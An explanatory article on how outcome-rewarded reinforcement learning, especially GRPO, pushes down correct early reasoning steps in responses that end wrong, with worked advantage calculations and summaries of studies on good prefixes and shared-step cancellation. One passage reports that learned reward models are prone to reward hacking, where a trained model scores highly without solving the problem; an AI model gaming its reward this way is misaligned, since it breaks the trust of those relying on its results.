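# How outcome-rewarded training treats sound early reasoning steps in responses that end wrong

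## How one final score is applied to every step of a response

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with tests. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with an answer. The program checks the answer, and training adjusts the model to make right answers more likely. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) attribute much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding models to reinforcement learning of this general kind.

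Outcome-rewarded training checks only the final answer but adjusts the probability of every word of the reasoning that led to it. If a model sets a problem up correctly, works through several steps without a mistake and goes wrong in the last line, standard methods make everything it wrote less likely, including the correct steps. Researchers disagree about whether this harms the model.

### Sampling, reward and update

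A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. A response is one attempt at a question, from the first token to the final answer (often called a "rollout" or "trajectory"). Because the draws are random, the same model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

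An outcome reward is a score that depends only on whether the final answer is right, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In the best-known example, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a model for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between set markers, but did not constrain what the reasoning contained. They sampled 16 responses to each question and allowed each one up to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536, so a single right-or-wrong score could apply to tens of thousands of tokens.

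The policy gradient is the standard method for turning such marks into changes in the model. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. For each token in the response, the procedure works out which small change to the model's parameters would raise that token's log-probability in its context. It multiplies that change by a weight, adds up the results and moves the parameters a little way in the combined direction:

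update = sum over tokens of [ weight × gradient of log p(token | question, earlier tokens) ]

A positive weight pushes the token's log-probability up and a negative weight pushes it down, in proportion to the size of the weight. The actual change in probability can differ from this push, because all tokens share the same parameters and a push on one also moves others.

In the simplest version of the method, each token is weighted by the total reward still to come. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) applies this to outcome reward. Because no reward arrives before the end, the total still to come is the same at every token, so every token gets the same weight.

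Training on raw rewards of 1 and 0 would push right responses up and wouldn't push wrong ones either way. Wrong responses get pushed down when trainers subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model can expect on that question, from the reward. The result is called the advantage. A wrong response scores 0, and its baseline is above 0 whenever the model sometimes succeeds, so its advantage is negative. A baseline that depends only on the text so far makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

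### The group-relative advantage

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second model, typically about as large as the one in training, which estimates the expected reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO drops the second model, samples a group of responses to the same question, and takes their mean reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

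advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token of the response receives this one number. According to *G3PO* (2026), GRPO is often seen as having succeeded PPO as the most widely adopted method of its type.

Suppose a group of eight responses contains two right ones. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong response has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two positive advantages and the six negative ones add up to zero, as they do in every group. (These figures divide by the group size when computing the standard deviation, the convention in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026). Software that divides by the group size minus one would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

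Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, give the general formula. If a share p of the group is right, the advantage is (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) for right responses and −p/√(p(1 − p)) for wrong ones. For groups of eight it gives these values:

| Right responses in the group | Advantage of each token in a right response | Advantage of each token in a wrong response |
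|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The penalty on a failed response is therefore largest on questions the model usually gets right. When seven of eight responses succeed, the one failure has an advantage about seven times as large, in absolute terms, as that of each failure when only one of eight succeeds. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

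Practical versions of GRPO limit how far one update can move a token's probability, and often penalize drifting too far from a reference model. The original formula averages over the tokens of each response, so a token in a long response counts for less than one in a short response. Later variants pool the tokens of the whole group instead. None of these adjustments depends on whether a step was correct.

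### A worked example

In one example problem, a cook buys four boxes of six eggs and uses nine, and the model must find how many are left. Two of the eight responses in the group reach the right answer, 15. One right response and one wrong response start with the same two steps and first differ at the subtraction.

| Step | Text | Push from the right response | Push from the wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
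| 1 | Four boxes of 6 eggs make 24 eggs. | up (+1.73) | down (−0.58) |
| 2 | The cook uses 9, so 24 − 9 are left. | up (+1.73) | down (−0.58) |
| 3 (right) | 24 − 9 = 15. The answer is 15. | up (+1.73) | – |
| 3 (wrong) | 24 − 9 = 13. The answer is 13. | – | down (−0.58) |

A prefix is the opening part of a response, up to some token. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use "good prefix" to mean the steps of a failed response before its first error, which here are steps 1 and 2. Both steps are correct, but the failed response pushes them down as hard as it pushes down the bad subtraction, while the successful response pushes them up. Liu and colleagues describe such a pair as a gradient conflict. The net push on the shared steps across all eight responses depends on how many responses contain them and how those responses end.

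A response can also fail without any mathematical error. Deng and colleagues show one that reached the correct answer but did not present it in the expected format. The checker marked it wrong, so the update lowered the probability of every token in a correct solution.

### Two meanings of a sound step

People who say that training punishes "good" or "sound" steps can mean two different things, and much of the disagreement depends on which.

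A step is valid if it is logically or factually correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Later steps build on the first error, so whether each of them is correct by itself no longer has a clear answer. The good prefix therefore stops at the first error, even if a later line contains correct arithmetic.

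A step may instead be high in value, which is the chance that the current model reaches a right answer when it continues from that point. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explains that researchers usually estimate value by letting the model continue many times from the same prefix and calculating the share of continuations that end correctly. If the model continues eight times from step 2 of the egg problem and gets 15 only once, the estimated value of that point is 1/8, even though both steps are valid.

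Low value after valid steps occurs in practice. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined a problem about wind pressure on a sail whose last step is the cube root of 2048. The untrained model carried out all the key steps before the cube root with high probability, but of 128 responses, 57.8% ended in 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6.3% ended in 12.8, the answer in the key. If reward requires matching the key, a model that has reasoned correctly as far as the cube root has roughly a one-in-sixteen chance of receiving it. The key is also imprecise, since the cube root is about 12.70. Value therefore depends on the checker as well as the model, and it changes as the model trains, even though the validity of the steps does not.

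A model can also reach a right answer through a wrong step, for instance by making a second mistake that undoes the first. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the use of a step's value as a measure of its validity. They labelled the steps of about 860,000 responses by sampling continuations, then trained a model on those labels to find the first error in a solution. It averaged 40.1 out of 100 on a benchmark for that task. A model trained on the same responses, but with labels from a language model that judged each step directly, scored 46.5, and one trained on a smaller set of human labels scored 56.5. When they kept only the responses on which the continuation method and the judge agreed on the error's location, about 40% of the data remained. Some of that disagreement must be noise, since eight continuations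 give a rough estimate and the judge also makes mistakes, but it is too large to treat value and validity as interchangeable.

In the policy gradient theory that Mishra and colleagues set out, the ideal weight for a token is how much choosing it raises or lowers the expected reward. Even a perfect estimator would give a negative weight to a valid step if this model fails more often after it than after the alternatives. Training that makes valid steps less likely is therefore not necessarily at fault. A stronger criticism would be that it makes steps less likely even when they improve the model's chances of success.

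### Scoring steps, and scoring models

A process reward model scores the individual steps of a response. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, formally define one as a function that cuts a response into consecutive pieces and assigns a reward to each. Under this definition, outcome reward is the trivial case in which the whole response is a single piece. The term "process reward model" is ambiguous in the same way as "sound step". *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some authors use it for models that judge whether a step is correct and others for models that estimate the chance of eventual success.

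*DeepSeekMath* included a version of GRPO with step scores. It set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalized scores of its step and all later steps, so later mistakes could still lower the advantage of a valid early step. DeepSeek went back to rule-based rewards for *DeepSeek-R1*. Its researchers had observed that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the model being trained learns to get high scores without solving the problem. They also cited the resources needed to retrain reward models.

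Comparisons between training methods usually report pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled responses is right. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) treats pass@k at large k as the proportion of problems a model can potentially solve, and reports that outcome-rewarded training raised pass@1 while lowering pass@256. A method that discards useful reasoning that happened to end in a wrong answer could produce that pattern, but so could other causes.

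Researchers normally estimate pass@k by sampling n responses, where n is greater than k, and counting the number c that are right. The estimate for one question is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the group of eight with two right responses, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The shortcut 1 − 0.75⁴ gives about 0.68, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

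### The dispute and its stakes

Liu and colleagues argue that outcome reward punishes sound steps in failed responses, and that training should protect the good prefix. Others argue that when correct and incorrect responses share a step, the opposite pushes on it cancel. Sullivan and Koller formalized this idea by showing that GRPO in effect scores a shared prefix by the average result of the responses that begin with it. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that models trained only on their wrong responses still improved, often matching models trained by standard methods.

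The question matters mainly because an update affects more than the problem that prompted it. The same parameters produce the opening steps of every other response, and there is good evidence that outcome reward changes how models approach problems in general. During the training behind *DeepSeek-R1*, responses grew longer and came to include checking, reflection and alternative approaches, though the reward did not directly target any of these. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on a single question. With a well-chosen one, the model's score on a 500-problem test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and words associated with self-reflection became more frequent in its answers to other questions. Part of the gain from such training comes from correcting the format of answers, so the increase overstates the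 change in reasoning.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues show more cleanly that a reward on the answer can change the early steps, because they controlled which methods the model had learned. They taught a small model two ways of solving arithmetic puzzles in scrambled symbols, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Before reinforcement learning, it used one or the other at random. After GRPO with outcome reward and groups of eight, it worked forwards on the puzzles that suit that method and backwards on the rest, and it solved at least 95% of new, longer puzzles. Models taught only one method levelled off at about 60% or 50%. The method is visible in the first few lines of a response, well before the answer.

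Habits learned this way can also weaken on harder problems. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained a model to find inputs that would make a short program produce a given output. On problems like those in training, it derived the inputs step by step in 85% of responses. On three harder sets the share fell below 50%, as the model went back to guessing whole inputs by brute force, and on the hardest set its accuracy was 6%. When the training mix also included an equal number of problems with exactly one solution, the model used derivation almost twice as often on the harder sets and was more accurate there, although the reward still depended only on the final answers.

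## The case that training punishes sound steps in failed responses

Several research groups, including Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Cliff* and Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *InT*, object that outcome reward punishes sound steps. Yang, Bai and colleagues suggest the problem could grow as training moves to harder questions, because more of the model's responses will be wrong and wrong responses tend to be longer than right ones, by 10,000 to 15,000 tokens on average in earlier studies. When a model uses software tools, one wrong call can bring the same penalty on dozens of correct actions, according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026).

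The complaint matters only if failed responses contain a good deal of sound reasoning and penalizing it deprives the model of something it could have used. Researchers have tried to measure both.

### How much of a failed response is sound

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, on mathematics problems and asked it to number its steps. They randomly sampled 3,000 wrong responses from the first three passes through the training questions and used a process reward model to find the first error in each. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the error. On average, the correct steps before the error made up 34% of all steps.

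These figures depend on how accurately the process reward model locates errors. Liu and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's o1 on 300 of the responses. The two models located the error at the same step in 60.3% of cases, while the process reward model placed it earlier than o1 in 25.0% and later in 9.3%. On a benchmark with known error locations, the process reward model was exactly right 63.2% of the time, too early 25.0% and too late 7.3%. The 34% figure is therefore rough, and more likely too low than too high.

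Longer responses can run for more steps before their first error. In the failed responses that Yang, Bai and colleagues examined, more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step, although they counted every stretch of text between line breaks as a step. Han and colleagues found that the first error moved to about the halfway point of wrong responses within about 50 training updates, then stayed there. Their training method did not penalize the correct opening of a wrong response, so the same shift may not occur under standard GRPO.

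None of these figures counts the correct steps a model takes after its first mistake. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model was asked for the sum of the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. The model correctly found 14 terms, from 105 to 196, but then added 105 and 196 to get 299 instead of 301, which gave a total of 2,093. In two later steps, both sound, it added the terms one by one to get the right answer, 2,107, and confirmed this with a second formula. It then went back to 2,093 as its final answer.

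One study counted sound steps in nearly 15,000 wrong responses from a model trained to write long reasoning. It treated a step after an error as correct if the step repaired the error or started a new approach. A language model acting as judge placed about 55% of the tokens in correct steps, and a process reward model placed about 32% there. Only 22% of the tokens were in steps that both rated correct. Even this lowest estimate is a substantial share of the text, but nobody has a precise figure.

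### Restarting from the good prefix

A correct opening might still be useless if, for example, it only restates the question. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, using the same model after three passes of training. They sampled 32 complete responses to each question, cut each wrong response off just before its first error, and had the model continue 32 times from each resulting prefix. For eight questions, all 32 complete responses were wrong, but the model reached the right answer from at least one prefix. Only one question was solved in a complete response but never from a prefix. They infer that on hard problems the model often fails because it leaves a valid line of reasoning rather than because it lacks knowledge.

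The two sides of this comparison did not get the same number of attempts. A question that the model failed 32 times can supply up to 32 prefixes, and 32 continuations from each add up to 1,024 more attempts. Suppose a model solves some question on 0.3% of fresh attempts. It will fail 32 times in a row about 91% of the time, yet 1,024 attempts will include at least one success about 95% of the time. The model might therefore have solved some of the eight questions with the same amount of extra sampling from scratch. The test shows that the model can reach right answers from these prefixes, but not that starting from them is more efficient than starting again.

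Yang, Bai and colleagues ran a comparison with equal numbers of tries on much harder problems. They took 334 competition problems that a four-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, and sampled 32 responses per problem from several starting points.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once, out of 334 |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
| The problem and the correct prefix | 31 |
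| The problem, the correct prefix and the original wrong step | 29 |
| The problem, the correct prefix and a corrected step | 80 |

The correct prefix gave the model no advantage over a fresh start, and the differences among the first three rows are small enough to be due to chance. In the terms of the previous section, these prefixes were valid but had almost no value to the model that wrote them. Penalizing them would have done that model little harm in the short run.

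The last row is more favourable to the critics. The same model wrote the corrected step after comparing its failed attempt with a reference solution, and with that one step in place it solved twice as many problems as from scratch. Some of the gain may come from information in the reference solution, although the researchers discarded corrections that contained the final answer. When the model wrote the correction without seeing a solution, the number of problems solved fell to 47. A valid prefix can therefore become valuable once the model learns the step that should follow it, but a model that has meanwhile learned to avoid the prefix would be less likely to reach that step.

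On easier tasks, errors in the prefix make a clear difference. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) restarted a seven-billion-parameter model from partway through its failed attempts at programming problems. At least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time when the restart point came before the first error, and 16.3% of the time when the prefix already contained the error. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged where each error was. Prefixes without the error also tend to be shorter, which leaves the model more room to change course, so the error may not explain the whole gap.

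### Training on failed responses

Another way to find out whether failed responses contain useful reasoning is to train a model to imitate them. Yang, Ye and colleagues did this with supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of every token in a given text. They built two training sets from an open collection of responses by DeepSeek's R1. Each held 19,000 responses to the same questions, but one set contained only responses with right final answers and the other only responses with wrong ones.

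| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 10.00% | 13.33% |
| After fine-tuning on wrong responses | 41.67% | 34.00% |
| After fine-tuning on right responses | 52.75% | 39.42% |

Training a model to imitate responses that all ended in a wrong answer roughly quadrupled its AIME 2024 score. This gain was about three quarters as large as the gain from imitating responses that ended in a right answer. Outcome-rewarded training would have lowered the probability of every token in the wrong responses.

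The result is weaker evidence about penalties than it may seem. R1 is a much stronger reasoner than the model that learned from it, and even its wrong responses show how to write a long solution, check it and try another approach. A model trained on its own failures doesn't have a stronger model's examples to learn from. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives the base version of Qwen2.5-14B as the starting model, while the results table compares the trained model with the instruction-tuned version. The experiment does show that a wrong final answer is a poor guide to whether the reasoning before it is worth learning.

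### How a penalty on the opening could do harm

Besides the conflict over shared steps in the egg problem, Liu and colleagues describe a case where the wrong response takes a different approach from every right response in the group. Its opening is sound and could have led to the right answer, but no sampled response got there from that opening, so no right response in the group raises the opening's probability.

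Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model chooses a sound approach 20% of the time and then finishes correctly 30% of the time, so it reaches a right answer by this route 6% of the time (0.20 × 0.30). An update on a failed response that took this approach lowers the probability of the whole text. If the opening falls to 18%, and the right ending rises to 31% because the wrong ending has become less likely, the route succeeds about 5.6% of the time (0.18 × 0.31). Lowering only the wrong ending would have raised the success rate to 6.2% (0.20 × 0.31). Repeated often enough, such updates would concentrate the model on the approaches that happened to succeed in early samples. Whether the loss on the opening outweighs the gain on the ending depends on how far each one moves, which can't be determined from this argument alone.

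Liu and colleagues also prove a result about a simplified model of reasoning, a tree with H steps in which few paths lead to a right answer. Learning a nearly optimal strategy from outcomes takes at least on the order of 2^H/H samples, while rewarding the good prefix reduces this to the order of H. For 20 steps, that is about 52,000 samples against 20, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Almost every response in such a tree fails, so outcome reward gives almost no signal. The theorem therefore measures what training loses by ignoring sound steps, not what it loses by punishing them.

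### What one update does to right responses

Deng and colleagues looked for direct damage to sound reasoning from penalties on wrong responses. Right responses in the same group contain similar reasoning, so if the penalties do harm it, those responses should gain less probability than they would without the penalties.

They used three small models, two from the Qwen family and one from DeepSeek, with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. For each mathematics question they sampled eight responses and kept the question only if the group contained both right and wrong ones. They then made a single GRPO update on that question and measured how much more or less likely the right responses had become:

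Δ(question) = average over the right responses of [ log p(response) after the update − log p(response) before it ]

They restored the original parameters before moving to the next question, so each measurement reflects only one question's update. A positive Δ means that the right responses became more likely, as intended. For comparison, they repeated each update with all negative advantages set to zero, which removed the downward push on wrong responses and left the upward push on right ones unchanged.

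An update meant to favour right responses made them less likely on a considerable number of questions with the DeepSeek model, and only slightly more likely on many questions with the two Qwen models. Removing the penalties made the gains much larger overall, and several times larger on many of the questions where they had been smallest. Deng and colleagues call the effect "lazy likelihood displacement", which covers both a fall in the probability of right responses and a rise too small to help much.

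The wrong responses behind the worst cases were often close to correct. For one of the Qwen models, the question with the smallest gain asked how many times a parabola f(x) with roots at 1 and 3 meets the graph of −f(x), and how many times it meets the graph of f(−x). The wrong response got the first count right but missed the only intersection with f(−x), which is on the vertical axis, so it answered 20 instead of 21. For the DeepSeek model, the worst case was a question about combination locks with the answer 770. The response reached 770 more than once but kept checking and hit the length limit before giving a final answer.

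Deng and colleagues present these as examples. They do not report how often the wrong responses were nearly correct when gains were small, compared with when gains were large. These counts would make the link between nearly correct responses and small gains much firmer.

They also estimated which tokens in a wrong response did the most harm when penalized. One question asked how many numbers below 30 are both odd and prime. The right response listed the ten primes below 30, listed the odd numbers, took the overlap and counted nine. The wrong response listed the same ten primes but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered eight. They estimated that the penalties that most reduced the probability of right responses fell on words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to the sound part of the solution rather than to the incomplete list.

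### Why the harm grows with similarity

Their explanation starts from the last stage of a language model. At each position, the model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden state, written h. It multiplies h by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Because the model uses the same matrix at every position, an update that changes it to make a token less likely in a wrong response also affects positions in right responses where the hidden state is similar.

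For one token in a right response and one penalized token in a wrong response, the effect through the matrix is proportional to:

− (size of the penalty) × α × ⟨h in the right response, h in the wrong response⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large and positive when two hidden states point in similar directions. The factor α is the inner product of the model's prediction errors at the two positions. The error at a position is a vector with 1 for the token that appears and 0 for all others, minus the probabilities the model gave those tokens.

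Penalizing a token in the wrong response harms the right one if α is positive and helps it if α is negative. In the egg problem, suppose that in both responses the model gives the token "24" in step 1 a probability of 0.8 and a single alternative 0.2. The error is (0.2, −0.2) in both, so α is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Since α is positive, penalizing "24" in the wrong response also makes it less likely in the right one. At the subtraction, suppose the model gives "15" a probability of 0.25 and "13" a probability of 0.75. The error is (0.75, −0.75) in the right response and (−0.25, 0.25) in the wrong one, so α is −0.375. The minus sign of α cancels the minus sign of the penalty, so penalizing "13" makes "15" more likely.

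By this formula, training on a failed response can harm correct responses through the steps they share with it and help them at the point where it goes wrong. The harm from a shared token is slight if the model was nearly certain of it. Raising the token's probability from 0.8 to 0.99 reduces α from 0.08 to 0.0002. But a long response has many shared tokens and perhaps only one decisive error.

The theorem adds up these effects over a whole group. For a given right response, it considers the quantity

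p⁻ × Σ α ⟨h right, h wrong⟩ − p⁺ × Σ α ⟨h right, h right⟩

The first sum pairs every token of the right response with every token of every wrong response. The second pairs the right response's tokens with those of all right responses in the group, including its own. The weights p⁻ and p⁺ are the sizes of the GRPO advantages for wrong and right responses. The larger the whole quantity, the less the probability of the right response rises. By a corollary, where prediction errors match, penalizing a token in a wrong response does more harm the more closely its hidden state resembles those in the right responses. Penalizing nearly correct responses would therefore do the most harm. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theorem to models that use search tools. It adds that wrong responses to which the model assigned low probability do more damage,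 because their prediction errors are larger.

The proof simplifies real training in several ways. It treats each hidden state as free to move independently, whereas all hidden states in a real network depend on the same parameters. It assumes very small updates without the usual limits on their size, and it omits terms that depend on the geometry of the matrix. It also assumes that all responses in a group begin with different tokens, so the theorem covers similar steps in responses that differ from the first token but does not directly cover responses that share an opening.

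To test whether the quantity predicts anything in practice, Deng and colleagues ranked questions by it and compared the ranking with the measured changes in probability. For the DeepSeek model, the formula's top ten out of 57 questions included five of the ten with the smallest gains. For one of the Qwen models, the top ten out of 47 included six. Ten questions chosen at random would have included about two in each case. The formula explains part of the effect but leaves much of it unexplained.

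### What happens without any penalties

Deng and colleagues say that penalties can also help, which is a reason not to simply drop them. In one of the Qwen models, the right responses to some questions gained more probability with penalties than without them, as expected from the negative values of α.

Penalties also helped accuracy. Deng and colleagues trained that model on a set of competition problems, once with standard GRPO and once with updates from right responses only. Across five mathematics benchmarks, standard GRPO averaged 41.14% and the version without penalties averaged 39.84%. The 1.3-point difference is small, and about half of it comes from a single question on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. But the single-update measurements would suggest the opposite result, since removing penalties had generally made right responses more likely.

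The two results are compatible because Δ and accuracy measure different things. Δ measures how one update changes the probability of the particular right responses in one group. Accuracy depends on all the responses a model might give to new questions, including the wrong ones that penalties have made rarer. Penalties can therefore improve accuracy even if the probability of known right responses rises less, as long as the model also stops making its most common mistakes.

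Critics of uniform penalties generally accept this. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which describes the same comparison, rejects training on right responses alone and calls for a token-by-token assessment of the wrong ones. Scaling down the penalty on every token of the wrong responses did not help either. When Deng and colleagues did so by a factor that depended on how often the model solved the question, the average was 40.00%, again below standard GRPO. In these runs, any harm the penalties did to sound steps was smaller than the good they did elsewhere. The critics' case therefore depends on whether training can separate tokens in sound steps from those in faulty ones.

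## The case that opposite pushes on shared steps cancel

Standard GRPO doesn't score individual steps, but it can still treat sound and faulty steps differently. Several responses often share a step, and the net push on that step is the sum of the pushes from all of them. A sound step in a failed response may therefore get no net push down, or even a net push up. This defence rests on a calculation older than language-model training, which two recent papers apply to GRPO.

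### The average push on a token

A model converts scores called logits into token probabilities. Raising one token's logit makes that token more likely and all the others less likely.

Suppose a response reaches some point and the model draws a token there. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the resulting change in each logit, where p is a token's probability at that point:

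drawn token: step size × (1 − p) × advantage
every other token: − step size × p × advantage

A failed response has a negative advantage, so training lowers the logit of the step it took and raises the logits of all the steps it could have taken instead by the same total amount.

The next step is to average over all the responses that reach this point. Write b for the baseline. Responses that draw the token make up a share p of the total, and their average reward is the value of the text after the token. The average reward of all responses that reach the point is the value before the token. Leaving out the step size, the average push on the token's logit is

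p × (value after − b) − p × (value before − b) = p × (value after − value before)

The baseline drops out. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the same result. An earlier version in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) includes an extra factor for how often the model reaches the point. That factor is never negative, so it changes the size of the push but not its direction.

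On average, training pushes a step down only if the step lowers the model's chance of success. If every response takes the same step, the chance of success is the same before and after it, so the net push is zero.

To see how this works when most responses fail, suppose 100 responses reach the same point. 80 take a sound step, and 30% of those succeed. The other 20 take an alternative step, and 5% of those succeed. In total 25 succeed, so the baseline is 0.25. For simplicity, each step is a single token, and the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.

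| Responses | Number | Advantage | Push of each on the sound step | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step, right answer | 24 | +0.75 | +0.15 | +3.6 |
| Sound step, wrong answer | 56 | −0.25 | −0.05 | −2.8 |
| Alternative, right answer | 1 | +0.75 | −0.60 | −0.6 |
| Alternative, wrong answer | 19 | −0.25 | +0.20 | +3.8 |

The total is +4.0, or +0.04 per response, which matches the formula, 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.25). The sound step's logit rises even though more than two-thirds of the responses with that step fail and each of those failures pushes the logit down. Almost all of the net gain comes from responses that took the alternative and failed.

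Training can still push the model away from a sound step if the alternatives succeed more often. In the previous section's hypothetical example, the model chooses an approach 20% of the time and completes it correctly 30% of the time. If its other approaches succeed 10% of the time, the value before the choice is 0.14 and the average push on the approach is 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.14) = +0.032. If they succeed 50% of the time, the value before the choice is 0.46 and the push is −0.032. The approach is equally valid in both cases. Moving away from it in the second case improves accuracy on this question but makes the model's attempts less varied.

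Liu and colleagues worried about groups in which no right response uses the failed response's approach. With only eight responses in a group, this will often happen by chance. In other groups the approach will succeed, and the calculation averages over both kinds of group. An approach that does better than the model's alternatives therefore gains over time, provided the model samples it often enough for its successes to appear.

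### Uniform weights and noise

Mishra and colleagues call GRPO's equal weighting of tokens a failure of credit assignment because it cannot separate the tokens that caused a result from those that merely accompanied it. This is true for a single response, but averaging over many responses does separate them, as the formula shows.

In *OPPO*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) explain how the two views fit together. The ideal weights are the changes in value from one token to the next. Summed over a response, these changes equal the final reward minus the value at the start, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once.

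In the egg problem, suppose all eight responses contain steps 1 and 2, and the model's chance of success is 0.25 until it does the subtraction. For a response that ends in 13, the ideal weights are 0 for steps 1 and 2 and −0.25 for the wrong subtraction. GRPO, before dividing by the standard deviation, gives −0.25 to all three steps. The two right responses each give steps 1 and 2 a weight of +0.75, and the six wrong ones each give them −0.25, so GRPO's weights on each shared step add up to 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0, the same total as the ideal weights.

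Equal weighting gives the same average update as ideal weighting but adds noise. Li and colleagues point out that tokens with no effect on the outcome contribute nothing on average, yet still add random variation to every update, and this variation can be large. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.5 at a point where the model succeeds 25% of the time, and it raises the chance of success by five percentage points, its average push is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The random variation in the push, averaged over eight responses, has a standard deviation of about 0.077, three times as large, so a single group can easily make a helpful step less likely. It would take about 75 responses through that point to bring the variation down to the size of the average push.

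### What the average leaves out

The derivation uses a fixed baseline, whereas GRPO computes its baseline from the same group of responses, but this makes little difference. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), comparing each response with the group mean is the same as comparing it with the mean of the others, which introduces no bias, and then multiplying by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. In a group of eight, this shrinks every push to seven-eighths of its size.

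Dividing by the group's standard deviation does introduce a bias, as *ViRA* (2026) notes, because the divisor depends on the same rewards. With rewards of 1 and 0, however, the bias does not change the average direction of the update for a given question. If K of the G responses are right, the update without the division is

K(G − K)/G × (average gradient of the right responses − average gradient of the wrong ones)

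The division changes the first factor to √(K(G − K)). With or without the division, this factor is positive whenever the group contains both right and wrong responses, and on average the difference in brackets does not depend on K. The division therefore changes how much each question counts in training, but not which steps become more likely on average. This does not hold if trainers give partial credit or weight responses by their length.

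A more serious simplification is that the formula treats each point in a text as if it had its own logits, ignoring the effect of shared parameters. With shared parameters, the average update still points in the direction that increases expected reward fastest, but the probability of a particular step can fall in a context where that step would have helped.

Zabounidis and colleagues studied this effect in computer games. In one of their examples, a player must walk down a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend". Choosing "descend" in the corridor achieves nothing, so training makes it less likely there, and the shared parameters carry the reduction over to the staircase before the player has ever reached it. If the network represents the two places similarly, the probability of "descend" at the staircase is at most

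e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of possible actions and K is the sum of the pushes carried over so far. In their trained networks, the correlation between representations of such places was between 0.4 and 0.8. The networks were small and the task was not language, but the mechanism requires only shared parameters. A reasoning step that is usually unhelpful could in the same way become rare on the few questions that need it.

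### Shared openings within one group

The average-push formula describes what happens over many samples. Sullivan and Koller proved a result that holds exactly within a single group of any size. At each token, GRPO has the same effect as if all the responses in the group that are identical up to and including that token had each received their mean reward.

The proof is short. Because the responses have the same earlier text and the same next token, their updates at that token all point in the same direction, and only the weights differ. If n responses share the opening, their advantages add up to

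n × (mean reward of the responses sharing the opening − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

That is the same total as if all n continuations had received the mean reward. The mean is also a rough estimate of the opening's value, so GRPO scores shared steps by sampling, much as researchers do when they set out to estimate a step's value.

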